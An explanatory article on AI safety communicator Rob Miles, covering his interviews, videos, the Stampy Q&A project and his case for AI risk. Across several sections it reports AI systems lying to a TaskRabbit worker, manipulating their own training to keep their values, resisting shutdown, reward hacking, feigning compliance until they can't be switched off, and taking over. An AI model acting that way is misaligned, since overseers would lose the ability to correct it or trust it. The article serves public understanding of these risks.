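# Rob Miles on The Inside View: his 2022 interview on YouTube, AI risk and explaining it to the public

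## The interview and the channel behind it

Robert (Rob) Miles is a British science communicator whose YouTube channel explains AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Much of his work concerns AI alignment, the part of AI safety that deals with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. In 2022 Michaël Trazzi interviewed him for nearly three hours on the podcast The Inside View, in an episode titled "Robert Miles–Youtube, AI Progress and Doom". They talked about making videos, a question-answering project Miles was building with his viewers, and why he was not very optimistic that humanity would survive.

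### Miles and his videos

Miles came to AI safety from computer science at the University of Nottingham, where he began a PhD but left without finishing it. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, the introduction to an August 2025 podcast interview, Liron Shapira says Miles left in 2011 to work entirely on AI safety communication. The year may well be right, but the reason doesn't seem to fit the chronology. Computerphile, the YouTube channel where most viewers first saw Miles, only started in 2013, and he didn't begin posting AI safety videos on his own channel until 2017.

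On Computerphile, the filmmaker Sean Riley asks computer scientists, many of them from Nottingham, to explain topics in their field. Miles talked about cryptography as well as AI. In one of his best-known appearances, from 2017, he explained that a robot whose only goal is to make a cup of tea would have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because it couldn't make the tea once it was off.

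His own channel has a narrower focus. Upcarta, a directory of online creators, reprints what appears to be the channel's description of itself: "Videos about Artificial Intelligence Safety Research, for everyone." Because the subject is research, a typical video works through the reasoning behind a published idea, including objections to it. "For everyone" means that Miles assumes no training in machine learning.

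His series on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a good example. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them then at Google or OpenAI, published that paper in 2016 to show that worries about AI accidents could become ordinary research questions. Its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (a side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might shut off its camera (reward hacking). Its owner can't check all its work, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. It should experiment with mopping techniques, but not by putting a wet mop into a power socket. Habits it picked up in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

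Miles took these up one at a time, beginning with side effects, a problem whose difficulty gives a fair idea of what he asks of a lay audience. Nobody can list every object that a robot should leave alone. The designer could instead penalize change in general, scoring the robot on its task and then subtracting points in proportion to how far the room differs from its starting state. But people also change the room when they walk in, move chairs and drink the coffee, and a robot that loses points for every difference has a reason to stop them. So the designer might compare the room with how it would have been had the robot done nothing. That is better, but the robot must now predict what would have happened without it, and the designer must still choose a measure of difference that counts a broken vase for more than a displaced speck of dust. These problems can arise even if the robot is neither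 malicious nor very clever.

Other videos deal with more advanced systems. Soroush Pour, a software engineer who hosts a podcast on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do), interviewed Miles for *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024). The episode's description cites three topics as a sign that the channel goes deeper than most. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything. Another is instrumental convergence, the observation that systems with quite different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. The tea robot is an example. The third is inner misalignment, which occurs when training produces a system whose own goal differs from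 the one its trainers were rewarding.

In May 2021, Miles told Spencer Greenberg on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he saw no reason to make a video on a topic if he would send a curious person to somebody else's. This standard makes him slow, and he sometimes abandons a video halfway.

The audience is large for material of this kind. In March 2024 the channel had 145,000 subscribers, and its most popular video had about 600,000 views. Pour called it the most popular series of videos on AI alignment. A year and a half later, Shapira called Miles the most popular AI safety educator on YouTube and said his videos had millions of views in total. Podcast hosts have reason to praise their guests, so the counts are more reliable than the rankings. But both counts date from well over a year after the interview with Trazzi, when ChatGPT had already brought the subject a much larger audience, so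 they are a poor guide to how many people were watching Miles in 2022.

### The Inside View

Trazzi took the name of his podcast from forecasting, where an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the case. Someone taking an inside view of how long a kitchen renovation will take would list the jobs, estimate each one and add them up. For an outside view, also known as reference class forecasting, they would ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. In *About*, Trazzi quotes a definition along these lines and describes the podcast as a place for people to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

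The outside view tends to work better for kitchens, because people forget the jobs that go wrong. It is much less clear which past cases to compare with advanced AI. Trazzi's published episode outlines show that guests on *The Inside View* used both approaches. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, likened predicting AI to predicting the Industrial Revolution. Alex Lawsen, who had made a series of videos on forecasting, discussed why fitting curves to economic growth is not enough to forecast AGI. Curtis Huebner, head of alignment at the research collective EleutherAI, started from how much computation a dangerous model would need. An inside view is only as good as the model of the world behind it, and it takes time to get someone to explain that model, which may be why so many of the interviews run past two hours.

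Some of Trazzi's guests were not worried about AI risk. He wrote in the notes to one episode that he sometimes looks for guests with differing views on existential risk, so that people in AI talk to each other more and coordinate better. Three episodes before Miles, he interviewed Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University who thinks AGI is not a coherent concept. The guest immediately before Miles was Connor Leahy, who had just founded Conjecture, a company that aimed to make AGI safe. Miles was slightly unusual among these guests because his videos mostly explain other people's research, while on the podcast he was expected to give his own opinion.

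### When it took place and what it covered

Trazzi's notes for the Miles episode are undated, but the episodes around it help to date it. Four episodes earlier, Trazzi's first interview with Ethan Caballero, a PhD student working on how AI systems improve with scale, covered PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022. Trazzi's second interview with Caballero came eight episodes after the Miles interview, and Trazzi's episode list for *The Inside View* dates it to 3 November 2022. The Miles episode therefore appeared between April and the start of November. Summer is most likely, because two episodes after Miles, Trazzi and the philosopher Robert Long discussed as recent news the controversy over LaMDA, the Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers had declared sentient in June.

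The interview may have been recorded well before its release, since Trazzi held back another interview, from June 2022, for more than a year. Either way, Miles and Trazzi spoke before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their 18 minutes on chatbots were therefore about a technology that most people had never used, or knew mainly as an irritating feature of customer service pages.

Trazzi divided the episode as follows.

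| Start | Trazzi's chapter title | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | Intro | 2 minutes |
| 0:02:25 | Youtube | 26 minutes |
| 0:28:30 | Stampy | 23 minutes |
| 0:51:24 | AI Progress | 16 minutes |
| 1:07:43 | Chatbots | 18 minutes |
| 1:26:10 | Avoiding Doom | 33 minutes |
| 1:59:34 | Formalising AI Alignment | 15 minutes |
| 2:14:40 | AI Timelines | 11 minutes |
| 2:25:45 | Regulations | 15 minutes |
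| 2:40:22 | Rob's new channel | to the end |

This report uses these notes, a short summary and a timed outline, as its record of the interview. They show what the two men discussed and for how long, but not what Miles answered. For his positions on particular questions, the report relies on other interviews he gave before and after this one.

The interview spent nearly fifty minutes on communication, first on Miles's YouTube work and then on Stampy, a chatbot that his Discord community was using to answer comments under his videos. About an hour and fifty minutes went to AI itself, and the longest chapter was on avoiding doom. Regulation got about as much time as the attempt to state the alignment problem formally, which is a fair amount for a presenter whose channel is about technical research. The last chapter was about a new channel of Miles's, whose name isn't in the notes.

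Two of the chapter titles use jargon that was common among Trazzi's guests. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks. They are hard to compare because people choose different milestones, so two estimates can have different dates without contradicting each other. In Trazzi's outlines, for example, Huebner's median date for AGI is around 2028, while the interview with Avin includes a 50% chance of "human-brain performance" by 2038.

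Doom is an informal word for human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. A person's P(doom) is the probability they give it, though the wording also varies by speaker. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their forecasts, told Trazzi there was a 7% chance that AI destroys the world. Huebner put the probability of doom at 90%. For Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, the question was the chance of dying before 2100 because of unaligned AI, while the other two titles have no deadline.

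Miles returned to the podcast in September 2023 for a four-minute item on this difficulty, based on the post "My views on 'doom'" by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People often quoted different numbers as Christiano's, and in the post he separates the questions behind them. He estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future in some way by the end of that period.

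## Why his videos became rare, and the Stampy project

Miles spoke to Trazzi in 2022, during a fourteen-month gap between full-length videos on his own channel. The gap began after an October 2021 video about experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goal during training. It ended in December 2022, a little over a week after ChatGPT's release, with a video on why language models state falsehoods. The next gap lasted about eighteen months, until he released "AI Ruined My Year" in June 2024.

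NeatNit, a viewer who summarised that video on the discussion site Lemmy, said the wait was about a year. This may be because Miles had posted a few very short videos in the meantime, mostly to advertise courses and jobs in AI safety.

### What he was doing instead

Trazzi's notes don't include Miles's reasons for the gap. The high standard Miles described to Greenberg in 2021 is part of the reason, but he already had that standard when he was posting every few months, so it doesn't explain why he slowed down further.

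Stampy probably took some of his time. Trazzi introduced Miles as someone who had lately been working on the Discord community that ran it, though the notes don't show how many hours this took or whether Miles would otherwise have spent them on videos. According to NeatNit, Miles said in "AI Ruined My Year" that his work had changed from a fun and interesting hobby into something important, and that his own influence frightened him. That isn't enough to conclude that he stopped posting for those reasons.

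Miles also kept doing public work. In February 2023 he explained ChatGPT on Computerphile, and he narrated films for Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated videos about AI and the long-term future. He recorded the item on Christiano's probabilities with Trazzi that September, and in November he gave Pour a long interview that included what he was working on at the time. In most of these cases somebody else did the filming, editing or animation, whereas the videos that became rare were those he had to write and produce for his own channel.

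### "AI Ruined My Year"

Miles used his return to review what had happened in AI since his last video. One of his examples was the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally missed the move expects her to look in the basket. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could answer the standard question but failed when the names and objects were changed, while GPT-4 answered correctly even with the changes.

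He also described an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it needed help because it was blind.

A commenter under NeatNit's summary, who had followed the channel for years, thought Miles had misread the first example. The Sally-Anne test is in the training data of both models, and GPT-4 may just be better at recognising it in disguise. The test also assumes a human child, who will almost certainly develop this understanding eventually, and it's unclear what a pass means for anything else. These are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-4 understands minds as a child does. They matter less for safety, where the concern is whether a model can predict what people will believe well enough to mislead them.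 The TaskRabbit story is more relevant to that concern, although it is only one incident.

The same commenter took Miles's main point to be that AI safety had moved into mainstream technical and political debate, with many researchers, some of them very well known, trying to slow or stop the development of new models until safety research caught up. The commenter worried that politicians would now neglect present harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies Black people and hiring software that discriminates against them. They also thought Miles should have said more about why a technology company might want people to believe its product could destroy the world. That's a reasonable criticism of the video, but a company's motive for making a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Another commenter had found the early videos far-fetched and paranoid when they first watched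 them, but no longer did.

Miles has posted more often since then, but still infrequently. In November 2024 he released a video on how to get useful work out of an AI system that its developers don't trust. *Robert Miles AI Safety*, a copy of YouTube search results from July 2025, lists a 23-minute career advice video that was then two months old. He had therefore released three full-length videos in about a year, compared with one in the 31 months between October 2021 and June 2024. It is less clear how regularly he has posted since the summer of 2025.

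### How Stampy worked

The volunteers' Stampy takes its name from a thought experiment that Miles presented on Computerphile, about a machine built to collect as many stamps as possible. The machine becomes so good at this that it eventually starts turning everything else, including people, into stamps.

The bot copied a viewer's comment from YouTube to Miles's server on Discord, a chat service. Volunteers there drafted a reply, and other members who approved of it gave it a "stamp". When the draft had enough stamps, the bot posted it under the original comment. Trazzi called Stampy a chatbot, which is slightly misleading because people wrote these replies.

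A member's stamp, or vote, counted for more if that member had received stamps from others, and more still if those others were well regarded. This definition sounds circular, because the weight of A's vote may depend on the weight of B's, which may depend on A's. Google's founders faced the same problem with web pages when they designed PageRank, which treats a page as important if important pages link to it. The solution is to find a set of weights that are consistent with one another.

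Suppose, for example, that the server has only three members. A has split her stamps equally between B and C, B has given all his to C, and C has given all hers to A. Everyone starts with a weight of one third. In each round, each member passes on their weight in the same proportions as their stamps, so A's new weight is C's old weight, B's is half of A's old weight, and C's is the other half of A's plus all of B's.

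| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Stable weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The numbers settle after more rounds. Solving the equations directly also works: *a* = *c*, *b* = *a*/2, *c* = *a*/2 + *b*, and the three weights add up to 1. A ends up with as much weight as C even though only one person gave her stamps, because that person was C. A reply backed by A and C now scores 0.8, and one backed by A and B scores 0.6, although each has two votes. If the bot needed a score of 0.7 before posting, it would post only the first reply.

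This makes the vote hard to rig. Someone could open a hundred new accounts, but their votes would add nothing unless an established member had given them stamps. Unfortunately, this also applies to honest newcomers. Oliver Habryka, who rebuilt the discussion forum LessWrong with colleagues in 2017, experimented with a similar system there. *Improving on the Karma System*, a later post on the forum, reproduces his account of its problems. If new users have no voting power, the site loses an easy way for them to take part. And because everyone's weight depends on everyone else's, a person's score can change without anybody having voted on their work, which makes it less satisfying to watch the score rise. Giving each newcomer a small starting weight would help with participation but make fake accounts useful again.

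Volunteers in a related group, Alignment Ecosystem Development, built a version called EigenKarma for use on other sites. *EigenKarma trust at scale* describes a system with no common ranking, in which each user sees scores based on the people they have upvoted, the people those people have upvoted, and so on. That wouldn't have worked for Stampy, which needed one decision on each reply. Commenters on the post worried about gatekeeping and groupthink, and that concern applies to Stampy too. If the most respected members of a server share a mistaken view, they will stamp each other's replies, and the weighting will make their agreement count for more. A high score meant that trusted members liked a reply, which is a useful check on quality but doesn't show that the reply was accurate. Someone who had hoped to improve EigenKarma later described it as basically abandoned.

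### From YouTube comments to AISafety.info

When volunteers answered comments one by one, few people saw each answer, and others kept asking the same questions. The volunteers therefore stored questions and answers on a wiki and began to turn them into an interactive FAQ. They gathered more questions from monthly threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people could ask anything about AGI safety without worrying that it might seem dumb. Some people told them that serious readers wouldn't take a site fronted by Stampy seriously, so they made a more professional-looking version. The site eventually moved to AISafety.info.

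Writing answers was also a way to learn the subject. Four students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, all very new to AI, tried it for three hours a week over six weeks, or about 72 hours in total. They found it more engaging than ordinary study because somebody might use what they wrote, and the organisers concluded that anyone willing to learn could do the same. This was encouraging for recruitment, but readers who want reliable answers about AI risk may have less trust in those written by beginners.

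The project dealt with this partly by running two three-month "Distillation Fellowships", in which small teams of paid editors improved and extended the material. When Stampy's AI Safety Info announced a soft launch in 2023, the site had 280 finished answers and hundreds of drafts. The team asked specialists to check the answers in their own fields. It also asked for someone to lead the redesign, since volunteer developers were building the site and progress depended on which of them were available.

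The site was also to have a chatbot, this time one that wrote its own answers. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), a set of slides from April of that year, describes the design. The developers cut a large collection of alignment research into short passages. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it too and finds the closest passages. A language model then receives the question and these passages and writes an answer that cites them. For example, if someone asks why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI, the search should find passages on instrumental convergence even if they never use the words "switch off".

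The developers wanted to avoid hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Supplying the passages helps because the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, and the citations let a reader check the answer. This doesn't solve the problem, because the search may miss the best source and the model may misinterpret the one it gets. The slides also call for less jargon, answers that match the user's level, and a conversation in which users can ask for more detail. A $5,000 bounty for a conversational agent of this kind had attracted interest, and the slides list five prototypes, including Stampy's own.

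In mid-2023 the site had about 20,000 unique visitors a month across its various addresses, according to a team member replying to a question on LessWrong. Another member called the traffic pretty low, but the team hadn't yet tried to publicise the site. The person asking also wanted to know how many visitors went on to get involved in AI safety, and neither member gave a number. The visitor count doesn't show how much of the site people read.

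The team expected many more visitors once Miles had approved the site's quality and promoted it in his videos. The project was meant to answer questions he was too busy to get to, but it still relied on him for its quality check and its best chance of publicity, at a time when his channel had gone many months without a full-length video.

### What volunteers could and couldn't replace

Editors can correct an answer on a website the day they find a mistake, whereas a YouTube video stays mostly the same after it's uploaded. A website can also cover hundreds of questions, including ones that would never justify a video.

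The length of explanations is another reason to have both. In a LessWrong comment collected in *All of Robert Miles's Comments + Replies*, Miles disagreed that anything true must have a short, convincing explanation. In his experience, a short explanation leaves some people's reasonable objections unanswered, and one that answers them all is very long. He thought it should be possible to explain a specific point from cutting-edge research to a lay person, but that they would no longer be a lay person by the end. A good FAQ lets readers start with the short explanation and look up only the objections they have.

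But AISafety.info depends on readers wanting to look for answers. One person who replied to Miles liked the site but thought it was too vast and might not have enough punch to convince most people. Another called it a good FAQ but wanted something that set out the problem and why a lay person should care. A well-made video does that, because one person chooses where to begin and what to leave out. It's hard to get the same effect from hundreds of answers by dozens of people, even if each answer is good.

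The project was not cheap either, even with so much free labour. In an undated funding appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the Stampy's AI Safety Info team wrote that it normally spent about $12,000 a month but had cut this to $6,000 and was down to a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, which it said would last three or four months. That sum would have lasted more than six months at the reduced rate, so the team evidently hoped to return to roughly its normal spending. A stored copy of the page shows $395 raised, although the appeal may have only just opened.

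The team promised to use whatever money it had to finish a video with Miles and a better chatbot, one good enough to satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about AI risk for more than two decades. With more money, it hoped to write more answers, make more videos for Miles, produce short clips, translate articles and run outreach events.

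## Why Miles expected advanced AI to go badly

In his notes for the 2022 episode, Trazzi described Miles as "not that optimistic about humanity's survival". Greenberg (2021) had already taken Miles through his reasons step by step in *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, and Miles went over many of them again with Shapira in August 2025.

Miles's argument has four main premises: people can't fully specify what they want; a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off; AI systems may become far more capable than humans; and even a system that shares our values may build successors that don't. Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others.

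### Goals are hard to specify

Suppose the owner of a company tells a very capable AI system to make the balance of one bank account as high as possible. The system predicts the balance each possible action would produce and picks the action with the highest. The owner also cares about staying alive, looking after their family and obeying the law, but the system ranks actions only by the balance. Because money, time and materials are limited, the system can nearly always sacrifice something else to raise the balance a little, and a more capable system will find more ways to do this. The owner could add rules, but only about things they remember to mention. Miles told Greenberg that a system that protects the twenty things you care about most can still destroy the twenty-first.

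Miles said that a less greedy goal wouldn't remove the incentive to go too far. The owner could ask for a million dollars and tell the system that any more is worth nothing, but the system could never be certain of reaching the target. Say one plan has a 99% chance of producing exactly a million dollars and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected score is 990,000. Another plan aims for a billion and has a 99.9% chance of producing at least a million, which gives it an expected score of 999,000. The system chooses the second plan, although the owner has no use for the extra money. Once the money arrives, the system still has a reason to check the balance repeatedly and to build more machinery for checking it.

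Another proposal is to let the system learn what people want from examples, as image classifiers learn to recognise animals. Miles worried about how such a system would behave in situations unlike its examples. Researchers took a picture that a classifier labelled a panda with about 60% confidence and added noise too faint for a person to see. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. A system that searches for whatever its model of human approval scores highest will tend to end up in strange situations like this, where the model has had the least training. Greenberg compared this to salespeople with a revenue target, who close deals that bring in revenue but little profit.

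Miles acknowledged that nothing in the real world behaves exactly like the score-maximising system in these examples. In the 2021 discussion, Greenberg suggested that a human employee would know at once that hacking the bank was off limits, whereas an AI would have no way of knowing, and Miles agreed. That point is now out of date, because current language models do know this. It remains uncertain whether training gives a system a lasting motive to act on what it knows.

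Miles's 2025 version of the argument deals with this better, because a system can end up with a bad goal without anyone writing one down. He told Shapira that future systems might care about getting the right answers on benchmarks or, more likely, about a strange mixture of things that went along with high scores during training. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but we came to care about other things that tended to produce them. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and Miles pointed out that if men really cared about spreading their genes, they would pay the sperm banks.

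### Most goals give a reason to resist

Miles distinguishes terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. More money is useful to someone who wants to cure cancer, build a good stamp collection or win a marathon, so you can guess without knowing a stranger's plans that they would like some. The tea robot's reason to protect its off switch is also instrumental.

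The same reasoning applies to changing a system's goals. Miles asked his Computerphile host to imagine a pill that would make him perfectly happy for life as long as he killed his children. No loving parent would take it, because they would judge the offer by the values they have now. An AI system would likewise judge a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. If it understood its position well enough, it might also behave as its owner wished until the owner could no longer switch it off, and then pursue its own goal.

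Miles's argument requires only that the system has a goal and can predict that it won't achieve that goal if someone switches it off. People often object that this attributes a survival instinct to a machine that never evolved one, but the argument doesn't depend on such an instinct.

That understanding is why Miles considers generality so important. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, could never resist being shut down, because it could only plan moves in Go. A system that reasons about the whole world would treat a shutdown as another event to plan for. Developers could stick to narrow systems, but Greenberg pointed out that general ones are more useful and that well-funded companies were already trying to build them. Miles also didn't think that confining a general system to answering typed questions would make it safe, because the only obstacle to its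 goals would be the person reading the answers, and people are easy to manipulate.

By 2025 there was some experimental evidence. Miles told Shapira about tests in which Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to manipulate its own training to keep its values the same, and said the results were what he would have expected. The tests show that a trained model can reason in this way, but not how often it would do so outside a test that researchers designed to bring the behaviour out. The argument also works best for systems that pursue the same goal across many situations over a long time, and it's still unclear how closely any given AI system fits that description.

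### Systems may far exceed human ability

Some people accept all of this but doubt a machine could be clever enough for it to matter. They think humans may have already made most of the discoveries that intelligence makes possible, and that a smarter system would only do engineering a little faster.

Miles thinks this is plainly wrong, because a large group of people is already far more capable than one person. Shapira's example was the Apollo programme. Miles then imagined a project of that size in which everyone had the mental abilities of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found computer science. Such a project could do things well beyond humanity's abilities, even without any new kind of thinking.

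An argument he found even more persuasive was that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a technological civilisation. Culture changes much faster than biology, so if one of our less intelligent ancestors had been able to build one, it would have done so before evolution had time to produce us. He said the idea that we have already found everything worth finding would have sounded just as convincing in the year 1200.

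The evolutionary argument is clever, but it shows only that we are near the bottom of the range, not how far up the range goes. The comparison with Apollo is better evidence of that, but the programme also needed years of testing and a great deal of money, and intelligence may not reduce those needs as much as Miles's example suggests.

### Successors may not inherit values

If developers build a system that wants what they want, that system may then help design the next one. Miles and Shapira agreed that the new system would have to be aligned all over again, and that people reassured by how pleasant current models are tend to overlook this.

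A well-aligned system would presumably want its successors to share its values, for much the same reason we do. Miles accepts this, but says there is no guarantee that it would succeed in passing them on. A technique that works on a weak system may fail on a stronger one, and if the successor has a very different design, much of what researchers learned from language models may no longer apply. A more capable system might also be better than we are at solving the problem. The argument gives a reason not to rely on that, but doesn't show that it's unlikely.

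Miles also worries about what would happen if many AI systems competed and could rewrite themselves. A system that gave up art or friendship to become slightly better at gathering resources could copy itself faster than the others, and its copies would gradually take over. The economist Robin Hanson expects whatever replaces us to be a worthy successor. Miles said he doesn't understand that view, because competition would remove most of what makes human life worthwhile. He thinks an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could prevent this, but only if people aimed for it.

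### What a safety argument would need

Miles thinks people can worry about advanced AI without accepting every premise. He told Greenberg that it will have an enormous effect, good or bad, and that nobody has a convincing technical argument that the effect will be good. By 2025 he was comparing AI developers to engineers arguing over whether a skyscraper has an 80% or a 3% chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside, when either number would stop the project. Engineers are supposed to have a model in which the building stands, so that the remaining risk comes from mistakes in the model.

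This may also be the best guide to his views on formalising alignment, which took up a quarter of an hour of the 2022 interview. He had told Greenberg that writing out human values in advance had no chance of working, but he thought it important to have a rigorous, formal argument that a given system is safe, as computer security requires. Ordinary software can have bugs that users almost never run into, whereas a misaligned system would search for them.

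### How soon, and what might happen

When Shapira interviewed Miles three years after the 2022 episode, he recalled that Miles had put AGI about ten years away and asked whether that now meant seven. Miles thought seven years was plausible, but that less was more likely than more. His expected date had therefore moved from around 2032 to somewhat earlier, a small change given that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between. He said he hadn't learned much about AI in that time, because it was already clear in 2022 that larger models would keep getting better. If anything, he had expected slightly more progress in algorithms.

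His main scenario begins with AI systems that do AI research. At first people check the work every few minutes, then less and less often. Miles said a system that could work for a month without checking in would be on a different scale, because a month is enough for a whole research project. Eventually the systems find designs that work better than language models, and progress speeds up again. After several generations, very few people understand how the systems work or have good reason to believe they have the right goals. If such systems are capable enough and have goals, they will probably achieve them. Miles wasn't sure whether he found this scenario likely or just a coherent story.

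Evidence from late 2026 bears on parts of this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on their time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would go from 27 hours to a working month, about 165 hours, in nine or ten months. This supports Miles's expectation of steady progress towards automated research, though people couldn't leave a model alone for a month if it failed half the time. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings'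 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) also gives some support to his complaint about missing safety arguments. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Neither publication can settle whether much more capable systems would seize power, whether their successors would keep their values, or what P(doom) should be.

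### What his P(doom) means

Miles spoke publicly about the danger several times in 2023. Days after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, he described his fears of an AI arms race in a Computerphile video, according to lethalintelligence's *Curb your AI safety*. In May he gave a two-hour interview to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The title of MLST's *ROBERT MILES* (2023) includes what looks like a quotation from him, "There is a good chance this kills everyone", though "a good chance" could mean almost any probability from 10% upwards.

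In 2025, Miles told Shapira that anyone whose P(doom) was below 10% or above 90% was overconfident, and that any number in between was defensible. Shapira suggested that Miles's own estimate was really above 50%, but Miles still didn't give a specific figure.

The range is so wide because Miles says he can't predict how people will respond to the problem. He considers his view of the technical side fairly stable. He is fairly confident that things will go well if humanity makes all the right choices, and about as confident of disaster if it ignores the problem completely. If he is right about both, P(doom) depends almost entirely on how people respond. His opinion of humanity changes with his blood sugar, how well he has slept and how much time he has spent on X. The prediction can also affect the result. If everyone put the chance of doom at 99%, they would do more to prevent it, and the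 true figure would be lower.

He dislikes the word "doom" for a similar reason, since it suggests nobody can escape. He compared the situation to a ship heading for an iceberg that still has time to steer away.

Christiano's post "My views on 'doom'" is more precise, because it breaks his estimates into parts.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
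| – later, by smarter systems that those AIs build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. The takeover figure already includes the 11%. Christiano therefore thought that about half of AI takeovers would leave most people alive, and that humanity could lose its future without a takeover or mass death. The scenario he put at 7% is close to Miles's worry about successors, and he considered it about half as likely as a takeover by the systems that humans build.

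The figures in this post are Christiano's, although Miles read it aloud for the item that Trazzi released in September 2023. Christiano described them as best guesses that could change from day to day, and said that only the 15% had much to do with his job.

### Regulation and working inside AI companies

In 2021 Miles thought it might be best not to build AGI at all, or to build it very slowly and carefully, but that the world was too badly coordinated to do either. He and Greenberg discussed the unilateralist's curse. For example, twenty governments might each consider altering the atmosphere to slow global warming, when doing so would be a mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of deciding wrongly, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead, and the result affects everyone.

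Four years later he was more willing to argue for a halt. When Shapira asked whether he would press a button that created an international ban on developing more advanced general AI, he said yes, provided it had real enforcement and a clear rule for when to lift it. He doubted that real politicians would produce such a treaty without distorting it. But he thought everyone should at least admit it would be good, because people who assume agreement is impossible won't try to reach one. He wants the ban to stop progress on general-purpose agents, especially those that can help with AI research, and is happy for most other AI to keep improving.

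Miles and Shapira disagreed about whether people who worry about AI should work for the companies building it. Miles had recently made a careers video that mentioned the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shapira objected that these teams do the companies a favour, which he calls "tractability washing", by making the problem seem under control even if nobody there knows how to solve it. He also argued that safety staff are never in a position to conclude that the whole company should stop. He thought most worried people would do more good in government or public campaigns.

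Miles answered that people can join AI companies and still criticise them. The companies exist, and their culture will get worse if everyone sensible refuses to join. He wants safety staff to be pleasant colleagues who go to lunch every day, say openly that nobody is close to aligning a superintelligence and that the company should probably stop, and are prepared to blow the whistle. He was less sure than Shapira that the technical problem is intractable, which makes the research seem more worthwhile.

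Shapira and Miles disagreed less than it sounds, since Shapira only wanted most people to stay out of AI companies and Miles pointed out that most people couldn't get hired there anyway. But Miles's own observations count against his advice. He was disappointed by people who had left AI companies, apparently on bad terms, and kept quiet because of non-disclosure agreements and stock options. He also worried that running such a company gradually changes how a person thinks. His plan depends on employees resisting those pressures for years, and he gave little reason to expect that many would.

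## What his videos achieved and what he advises other communicators

If Miles is right that the outcome depends mostly on how people respond, it matters a great deal whether anyone can explain the problem to them. He has described in several interviews how he tries to do this. Some evidence about how effective videos like his are has been available since 2025, though most of it concerns how long people watch.

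### Why video, and how deep to go

In 2021 Miles told Greenberg that people aren't honest about where they learn things. Someone who has watched a video about a book will often cite the book because it sounds more impressive, and Miles admitted that he does this himself. Anyone who judges influence by what people cite will overrate books and underrate videos. He concluded that YouTube was neglected, and that a communicator who could accept some loss of status would have more influence there. The argument was stronger in 2021, when he had few competitors.

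He also thought that most communicators simplify too much. In his view, science television had stayed poor because producers who depend on advertising want as many viewers as possible. His own money came from fans on Patreon and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, so he could ignore YouTube's incentive to upload often. Greenberg was astonished that videos on such technical subjects could get close to a million views, but Miles was not surprised, because he considers AI safety the most interesting topic in the world.

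But Miles already had an audience from Computerphile when he started his channel. He told Shapira that the channel had about a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views, because he had mentioned it on Computerphile. A newcomer who copied his depth and irregular schedule might not attract viewers.

### Staying accurate

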